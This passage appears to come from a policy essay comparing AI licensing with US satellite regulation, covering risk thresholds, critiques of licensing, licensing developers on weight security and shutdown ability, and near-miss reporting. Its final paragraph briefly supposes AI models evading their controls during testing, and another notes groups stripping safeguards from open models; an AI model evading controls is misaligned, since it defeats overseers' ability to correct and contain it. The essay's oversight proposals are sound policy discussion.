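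American regulators can require the chance that a falling satellite injures someone to be below 1 in 10,000, and engineers broadly agree on how to calculate it. There is not yet an accepted figure for the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon, or an agreed method for finding one. "Default to yes" works for satellites because the FCC can check most applications against clear limits. Without such limits, an AI agency would have to rely on its own judgement, which could make it slow, or defer to the companies and risk being useless.

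Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective. They warned that a regulator would have to police more and more people as training becomes cheaper, and that licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Satellite regulation gives some support to the concern about competition. The FCC chose a flat $10 million bond partly to avoid penalising large constellations, but that sum, though trivial for SpaceX, could stop a start-up from seeking priority.

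Regulators could avoid the measurement problem by licensing the developer instead of each model. They could check whether a company protects its weights from theft, employs enough people to test its models and can shut down a faulty one. Inspectors already know how to judge some of this, especially security. Licensing developers seems more practical than approving every model, but it would not cover a group that downloads an open model and removes its safeguards.

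Governments could also adopt satellite-style reporting rules for AI without creating a licence. Satellite operators must report close approaches as well as collisions, so regulators can learn from near misses. Most AI incident rules apply only after serious harm or a clear danger of it. Governments could require a twice-yearly report on models that evaded their controls during testing, even harmlessly, without having to agree on how safe a model must be.
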